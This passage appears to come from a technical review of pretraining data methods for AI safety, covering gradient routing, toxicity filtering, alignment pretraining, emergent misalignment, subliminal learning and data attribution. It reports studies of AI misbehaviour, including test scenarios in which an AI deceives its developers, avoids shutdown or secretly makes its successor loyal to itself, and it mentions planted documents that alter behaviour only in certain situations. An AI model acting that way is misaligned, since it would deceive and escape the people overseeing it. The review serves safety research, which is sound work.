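If any of the filters described so far misses an unwanted passage, the model learns from it as it would from ordinary text. Other methods train on the unwanted text but try to control where in the network the knowledge is stored.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea. Suppose a model has one shared parameter and one removable parameter, and a virology paper has the gradient $(2, 0.5)$. With a step size of 0.1, ordinary training would change the shared parameter by $-0.2$ and the removable one by $-0.05$. Gradient routing sets the shared parameter's gradient to zero, so the virology paper changes only the removable parameter. After training, the developer deletes that parameter.

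With perfect labels, this would be a roundabout way to filter. When some labels are missing, it may help through an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Training on labelled virology papers builds virology features in the removable part of the model. When the model trains on an unlabelled virology paper, those features are active and already predict much of the text. That leaves less error to correct, so the shared part should learn less virology.

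One experiment, on a model with 303 million parameters, routed the training signal for the word "California" into one of the numbers that represent each token. After training, that number was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the experiment had never routed the signal for those words.

They then tested incomplete labels on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, aiming to remove stories that mention trees or forests, a fifth of the total. Whenever some of these stories lacked labels, routing removed the subject better than filtering did, but the model also got worse at other stories. A competing method, which processed tree stories in a separate module instead of the shared one, failed unless every story had its label. That fits the explanation, because that method switches off the removable module for unlabelled stories, so the module cannot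 absorb anything from them.

### Missed Spanish and missed biology

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method and compared it directly with filtering. Their version treats text in three ways:

| Text | When the model predicts | When training updates it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the forget domain | Whole network active | Only removable parameters change |
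| Confidently labelled as harmless | Removable parameters set to zero | Only the other parameters change |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | Whole network active | All parameters change |

The second row prepares the model for losing its removable part. Cloud and colleagues' version needed a short repair stage after the deletion.

The first test used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. Shilov and colleagues deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. With filtering, the model became much better at Spanish as soon as a few stories got through, whereas with routing its Spanish improved far more slowly. *DETER* (2026), which tests a method that suppresses a subject throughout pretraining, cites the same weakness in filtering.

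Shilov and colleagues measure this as leakage. When a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had trained on only 965,000:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

In the largest model, which had 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 even when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models, down to 8 million parameters. For filtering, it is 1 by definition.

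Spanish is probably an easy case, since almost every word identifies the language and a missed story looks just like a labelled one. The protection also made the model somewhat worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the routed model finished with about the same English loss as a filtered model had reached four fifths of the way through training.

A harder test used Wikipedia, with biology as the forget domain and a 254-million-parameter model. Here the missed labels were real, because each article had only one topic and biology also turns up in articles on medicine or chemistry. A weak filter removed only biology articles, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table shows how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to match each method:

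| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | Gradient routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Other subjects | −10% | −15% | 5% |

On biology, higher is better. The routed model matched an unfiltered model trained with 1% of the computation in knowledge, compared with 5% for the weak filter. It retained more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did, but far less than the weak filter.

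The 5% penalty in other subjects, which the paper also gives as 6%, understates what a developer would lose by choosing routing over filtering, because the filtered models used the training time saved on biology to learn more of the other subjects and so outperformed the unfiltered model there.

Routing also did not make the model harder to tamper with than strict filtering did. Restoring either model to the unfiltered level took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning on biology, compared with 85 million for the weak filter and 13 million for RMU. The case for routing therefore depends on how many labels are missing. In a separate set of Spanish tests, Shilov and colleagues varied both kinds of labelling error. Filtering removed Spanish as well as routing did only when the classifier caught every Spanish story, and routing's advantage was largest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of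 them.

### Several removable subjects in one model

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each sensitive subject its own removable module. They trained an 800-million-parameter model on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for private code. A developer could then offer the virology module to a vetted laboratory and switch it off for everyone else. Filtering the training data instead would require a separate training run for every combination of subjects.

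Training on text about a sensitive subject always updated that subject's module and, half the time, the shared parameters too. With the module switched off, the model performed about as poorly on the subject as a model trained on filtered data, although one would expect the shared updates to leak knowledge. When labels were incomplete, switching off the module removed the subject far better than filtering did. Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison with filtering on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the two methods performed similarly at every size. Under both, the effect on removed subjects grew with model size.

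Their fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens per subject. They expect an attacker with more text or computation to recover part of the missing knowledge, as happens with filtered models.

### What nobody has tested at frontier scale

If it was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model in Rathi and Radford's experiments took about $4 \times 10^{20}$ operations to train, roughly a millionth of Mohri and colleagues' figure for the largest current runs. Filtering became more effective with scale over the range they tested, but they warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that slip through, or from a handful of documents that a search tool puts in its prompt.

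*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applied gradient routing to models of up to 32 billion parameters, but it trained small added modules on top of a frozen pretrained model, so it provides little evidence about keeping knowledge out during pretraining. It does use monitors with systematic blind spots, which the earlier work didn't test because its unlabelled Spanish stories were a random sample. The documents that a real safety filter misses are likely to have something in common, such as unusual jargon or a language that the classifier handles badly. Absorption may be weaker for these documents, because the removable part has learned from labelled documents of a different kind.

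The targets in these experiments also made up a larger share of the data than a real target would. Rathi and Radford often removed about 20% of all tokens, and biology made up 3.7% of the Wikipedia text. Dangerous knowledge is a much smaller share of the web, so a classifier would have fewer examples to learn from, and a removable module would have less text to train on. None of the experiments measured whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

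Labels may become the hardest part to scale. Rathi and Radford labelled their data with models far more capable than the ones they trained. A developer training the most capable model so far has only weaker models to label the data, and nobody has measured how much weaker a labeller can be before it misses text that the new model could learn from.

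## Finding data that changes how a model behaves

A filter for dangerous knowledge can look for the knowledge itself, such as an explanation of how to grow a virus. Bad conduct is harder to filter for, because the harm depends on how a document changes the model, and someone who labels the document by its text isn't judging that. Training on racist abuse may teach a model to produce abuse, to recognise it, or both, and training on lists of numbers can change which animal a model says it prefers.

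Developers rarely release a model straight after pretraining. In post-training, they usually fine-tune it on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. A document that makes the pretrained model worse can therefore still improve the finished model.

### What toxicity filters removed

The makers of the web corpus C4 dropped every page that contained a word from a public list of obscene terms. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge and colleagues found that this filter removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only about 6% in white American English. These shares are approximate because an automatic detector assigned the dialects. The filter was also unusually likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people, including many that were neither offensive nor sexual.

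Welbl and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, filtered training data with a classifier instead of a word list. Their models produced less text that an automatic scorer rated as toxic, but they became worse at predicting text by and about marginalised groups. As detoxification got stronger, human raters disagreed more often with the scorer about the text it still flagged. The lower base rate of toxic output would explain this.

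### Toxic text that made detoxifying easier

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether toxic pretraining text could help the finished model. They trained billion-parameter models on the same 20 billion tokens of C4 and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in steps of 5% up to 25%. They trained each version twice and then tried several ways to reduce its toxicity.

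One of these was steering. Probes first find directions in the model's internal numbers that separate toxic text from harmless text. While the model writes, software then pushes those numbers away from the toxic side. Another was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better answer in each pair. The table shows average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 for two sets of prompts, and the loss on ordinary web text:

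| Pretraining text | Treatment | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% toxic | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Clean | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
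| 10% toxic | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The toxic text made the untreated model more toxic but the treated models less toxic. With more than 10% toxic text, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's.

Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores ideas. It has more ideas to represent than it has internal dimensions, so some ideas have to share directions. If $v_i$ is the direction for idea $i$, with length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other idea:

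$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

If toxicity has an overlap of 0.9 with anger, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.9 units away from anger. The model then loses an ability it needs. In a tiny artificial model with 12 features in 4 dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as its share of the training data grew. The evidence from the language models is less direct. Probes trained to detect toxicity were about 0.9 points more accurate on average in the model trained on 25% toxic text than in the model trained on clean text.

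A given steering strength can disturb the two models by different amounts, so comparing rows with similar loss is fairer. At a loss of about 2.85 to 2.88, the model with toxic text is far less toxic on Toxigen, but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts. The probe experiments used Toxigen text, which may explain the difference. The DPO result is stronger evidence, since toxicity fell on both tests at almost the same loss. The toxic text helped much less with ordinary fine-tuning on conversations, where Toxigen scores fell only from 39.3 to 37.6.

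The models with toxic text also trained on more text in total, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of toxicity from the effect of variety. The benefit depends on steering, and anyone who downloads the model's weights can turn the steering off and get the model that scores 49.5.

### Rewriting and tagging harmful text

A curator can also keep harmful text and change what a model learns from it. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues trained a safety classifier on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4 and used it to sort 600 billion tokens of web text. They then used a language model to rewrite harmful pages as explanations of the subject with context and warnings, and to turn harmful requests into conversations in which the assistant refuses and explains why.

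Harmful text that remained in the training data received a special tag. Once a model has learned to predict the tag, software can use those predictions to detect when the model's output is becoming harmful and choose a different continuation. Together, these measures reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 38.8% to 8.4% without hurting performance on general tasks. Filtering was only one of the measures, so the result is not evidence that filtering alone would work.

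O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered out text on weapons-related biology, expect filtering to work better against precise knowledge than against toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. This makes sense because a model needs many hard-to-guess facts to give useful help with virology, but can insult someone with words that every model learns.

### Pretraining on examples of good and bad AI

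Web text also describes AI systems, often as liars or killers. A model trained to continue text might adopt that role when the prompt identifies it as an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of DCLM text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They call behaviour misaligned when an AI acts against the people responsible for it, for example by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown.

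The main comparison had four models:

- The unfiltered model trained on ordinary web text.
- The filtered model trained on the same kind of text without most discussion of AI.
- The third model trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems misbehave.
- The fourth trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well.

The test had 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions each. In one, an AI designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 from a textbook. Only the article questions had matching synthetic documents. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last column is for models that had also gone through post-training and had a prompt telling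 them to be helpful, honest and harmless:

| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Bad examples throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Bad examples in midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 42 |
| Good examples throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Good examples in midtraining only | 6 | 4 | 14 |

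Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Before post-training, the article score was 4% with both methods and 9% with good examples alone. After post-training, the scores were 7% and 9%, so Tice and colleagues don't consider the extra filtering worthwhile.

The good examples may have helped because they showed an AI considering a bad option and rejecting it. The filtered model's training data contained almost no examples of an AI making such a choice. On a personality test, its answers were closer to random than the other models' answers, which suggests that it had learned little about how an AI should behave.

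The effect of good examples also persisted through further training on Python code and multiple-choice questions. After about 730 million tokens of this training, the models scored roughly the same as they had at the end of post-training.

### Bad examples that ended well

The model given bad examples throughout pretraining scored worse than the unfiltered model before post-training but better afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation that Li and colleagues gave for toxicity, which is that a behaviour is easier to train out of a model that represents it clearly.

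The midtraining results limit what a curator can conclude from this. Models trained on the bad examples only in midtraining, or in a short extra stage after it, still chose the misaligned action 42% to 43% of the time after the same post-training. Bad examples may therefore help early in training but do harm later. However, each condition had only one training run, and it is unexplained why the score of the model with bad examples throughout dropped sharply at the start of midtraining, when the share of bad examples had not changed.

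The post-training was also a weak test of what developers can achieve. Its safety examples dealt mostly with toxic or dangerous requests rather than deception by an AI, and it left out reinforcement learning. Two open models from Ai2, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, had no added examples of this kind, yet they chose the misaligned action 8% and 13% of the time under the same prompt. Although they differ from the experimental models in many ways, including much longer pretraining, their scores show that a developer can get close to 9% without special pretraining documents.

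### What the multiple-choice test measures

A model that answers at random scores 50% on this test, and so does one that always picks the first option, because each question appears in both orders. The unfiltered model had the strongest position bias, which pulls its score towards 50%. Some of the drop from 45% to 31% may therefore come from weaker position bias rather than a change in what the model predicts an AI would do.

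The same doubt applies to the rise from 45% to 51%, since 51% is about what guessing would give. It does not apply to the scores near 9%, or to the 73% reached when the bad examples came in the short extra stage, because a habit of choosing answers by their position cannot push a score that far from 50%. The test is therefore good evidence that text about AI can change a model's choices, but weaker evidence of how much ordinary web text does so.

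The synthetic documents closely resembled the test. For each article question, language models wrote about 2,800 documents showing an AI in a similar situation taking the good action, and as many showing it taking the bad one. A model given the good set was in effect trained on thousands of explanations of each answer.

The textbook questions were meant to check for this, and the good examples helped almost as much on them. But the same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about the same few dangers. A harder check used documents less like the test, such as public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion. About 880 million tokens of these stories worked far less well than the targeted documents.

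The right answers are also obvious to a capable model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time with a normal prompt, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A good score may therefore show only that a model has learned which answer sounds responsible. None of the tests gave the models tools or a long task in which they could actually misbehave.

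When the good examples ran through all of pretraining, average performance on seven ability tests fell from 49% to 45%, and the score on everyday physical tasks fell from 66% to 55%. Each condition had only one run, so it is unclear how much of this is noise.

The filter was crude. It removed a document if it contained a term such as "OpenAI", or if it combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "kills". The team adjusted the list until it caught all 230 relevant documents in a labelled set of 529 while removing less than a tenth of the corpus. Because they used the same documents to write and test the list, the perfect recall is weak evidence of its recall on the web. The team deliberately accepted low precision. For example, the filter removed a podcast transcript that advertised a networking course and then mentioned genocidal conflict with another intelligent species.

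### Narrow bad advice with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on code with hidden security flaws and found that the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear when the requests in the training data said the flawed code was for teaching. So whether code is harmful as training data can depend on the text around it, which a label based only on the code would not reflect.

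Good examples in pretraining do not prevent later fine-tuning on harmful advice from making a model broadly misaligned. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice, and all four became broadly misaligned. No pretraining condition was consistently better than the others.

The text that causes emergent misalignment may still come from pretraining. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) identified internal features that the harmful fine-tuning strengthened and traced them to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents did not cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material did. Removing every page about villains would therefore remove a lot of fiction without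 any proof that it removed the cause.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of misaligned examples in an artificial pretraining corpus. For tasks that were easy to learn, the share had little effect on how widely later misalignment spread. For a hard task, the ratio of this spread to the effect on the task itself rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. It is unknown whether natural text about villains or deceitful machines has a similar influence.

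### Traits hidden in numbers

Subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in 2025, is even harder to filter for. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on these lists. The copy named owls as its favourite animal more often than before, although no list mentioned an animal.

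This probably happens because the student starts from the same parameters as the teacher. Training it to imitate any of the teacher's output moves its parameters towards the teacher's, so it acquires the trait too. Cloud and colleagues prove this for a single small training step.

Later work found the same effect in ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a model with a preference paraphrased existing text, and strict filters kept only faithful paraphrases. Training a student model on paraphrases of unrelated text raised its preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points, and text that contradicted the preference still raised it by 18.1 points. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that traits also transferred in eight other kinds of task, after both fixed rules and GPT-4.1 had removed any reference to the trait.

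Most of the evidence for this effect comes from a teacher and a student built on the same model, and results for different models are mixed. A model that starts pretraining from random parameters has no such connection to the models that wrote text on the web. The effect is more likely to be a danger in later stages, when a developer trains a model on text that a related model has written or rewritten.

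Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites findings that it is brittle. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites an argument that the effect results from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. In the second paper's own experiments, once a trait had reached the first student model, it weakened only slowly as each student became the teacher of the next.

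Such data can arise by accident, but someone could also plant documents that look harmless and change a model's behaviour only in certain situations.

Even careful experts cannot detect any of this by labeling a document's content. It can help to record which model produced each document and to test that model for unwanted traits before using its output.

### Working back from bad behaviour

When a model misbehaves, its bad answers can serve as the trusted set. The curator then looks for the training examples that made those answers more likely, using the influence estimates described earlier. This is called data attribution, and it works in four steps:

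1. Collect a few dozen prompts and the model's good and bad answers to them.
2. Compute the change in parameters that would make the bad answers more likely and the good ones less likely.
3. Score each training example by how far it pushed the parameters in that direction.
4. Remove the highest-scoring examples, train again, and check whether the behaviour has become rarer.

The contrast in the second step keeps the method from finding examples that merely taught the model to write English or to give advice. The fourth step tests the scores, because a plausible score can still be wrong. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) notes that a long unsafe answer may contain only a few unsafe phrases, and the many ordinary words around them can obscure their signal.

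Attribution works almost perfectly on easy cases. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 clean ones and used attribution to find the harmful ones with nearly 100% precision. But openly harmful text is also the easiest kind for a content classifier to find, so this test doesn't show that attribution finds anything a classifier would miss.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, ran a more informative test. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which 45% of its answers to 44 unrelated prompts were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples, chosen in different ways, and trained again:

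| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None, or a random fifth | about 45% |
| Most influential fifth | about 40% |
| Least influential fifth | almost 55% |
| Fifth rated most harmful by a safety classifier | no significant change |
| Fifth rated least harmful by that classifier | about 47% |

Attribution found differences that the classifier mostly missed, but a drop of 5 points is a small improvement. Bad advice seems to cause misalignment even in very small amounts. Training on a random 5% of the set, or about 300 examples, produced as much misalignment as training on all of it. Removing 95% of the examples at random from a dataset made up entirely of such advice would therefore not reduce misalignment. However, it matters a lot which examples remain. One selection of 5% led to a misalignment rate of up to 60%, and another to only 20%. The same 300 examples might also cause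 less misalignment if they were mixed with good advice.

Paulo and colleagues also made a dataset of half good and half bad advice. The classifier separated the two almost perfectly and attribution did so less well, but filtering by attribution changed the model's behaviour at least as much as filtering by the classifier. The most influential examples differed between models, so scores computed with one model worked less well for another. A curator therefore could not reuse one list of harmful documents for every model.

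Smaller units may help here, as they did for medical knowledge. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) scored single tokens in bad medical advice and excluded the highest-scoring ones from the training loss. Emergent misalignment fell by a factor of 23 in a Llama model and 36 in a Qwen model, while excluding the same number of random tokens had no effect. In the Llama model, the influential tokens were more often expressions of unjustified certainty than medical terms, so a filter for false medical claims would look for the wrong words. However, the scores came from models that had already become misaligned, so a developer has to train a misaligned model before using this method.

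### When the harmful text looks like numbers

Attribution ignores what a document appears to be about, so in principle it could detect subliminal learning. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested this on three models, with three animal preferences each, and results varied widely. In one Qwen model, the highest-scoring tenth of tokens was enough to transmit the full preference for dogs, and removing whole lists by score also worked. The same method on the same model separated harmful from harmless lists much less clearly for elephants. In an OLMo model, scores for whole lists were almost useless except for dogs.

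A different method beat attribution in most of the token tests. It marks the tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers, about a tenth of the total. The method requires several teachers that differ only in the trait, which a curator with a suspect dataset will rarely have. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent reason why attribution worked in some cases and failed in others, so a curator would have to validate it each time.

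The most realistic test used data that a developer had released, which contained harmful examples by accident. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traced harmful responses in OLMo 2 to examples in its preference data. The method compares internal activations instead of parameter changes, and the researchers confirmed its findings by changing the data and retraining.

All these tests used fine-tuning or preference data, with thousands to a few hundred thousand examples. Scoring a whole pretraining pool this way would take a great deal of compute, and checking the result would require a new pretraining run. Attribution also needs observed examples of the behaviour to start from, so it can't trace misbehaviour that occurs only in situations nobody tested.

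### Predicting the effect before training

Developers would prefer to know how a dataset will change a model before training on it. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether language models can predict this by reading the dataset. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and recorded which of 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery and deception, became clearly more common. Forecasters then predicted the outcomes for the five most capable models, on datasets the forecasters had not seen.

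Leading models did badly when simply asked to predict whether misbehaviour would rise. The chance that they gave a higher probability to a case in which it rose than to one in which it did not ranged from 48% to 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Chen and colleagues reached 80% with a simple statistical model that combined a language model's ratings of the dataset with how often each kind of misbehaviour had appeared in earlier runs and how prone the target model already was to it. This statistical model needed labels from real training runs, so the trusted information came from measured effects rather than expert opinion about the text.

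They then used the forecasts to choose which examples to delete from 1,000 ordinary chat conversations that had already passed OpenAI's content filter. For all four models tested, training on the remaining conversations led to the least misbehaviour, or tied for the least, on multiple-choice questions. Comparisons with deleting the same number of conversations at random gave mixed results. In longer simulated conversations, GPT-4.1's misbehaviour score rose by 0.13 after training on the full set and by 0.09 after training on the filtered set, a difference within the margin of error.
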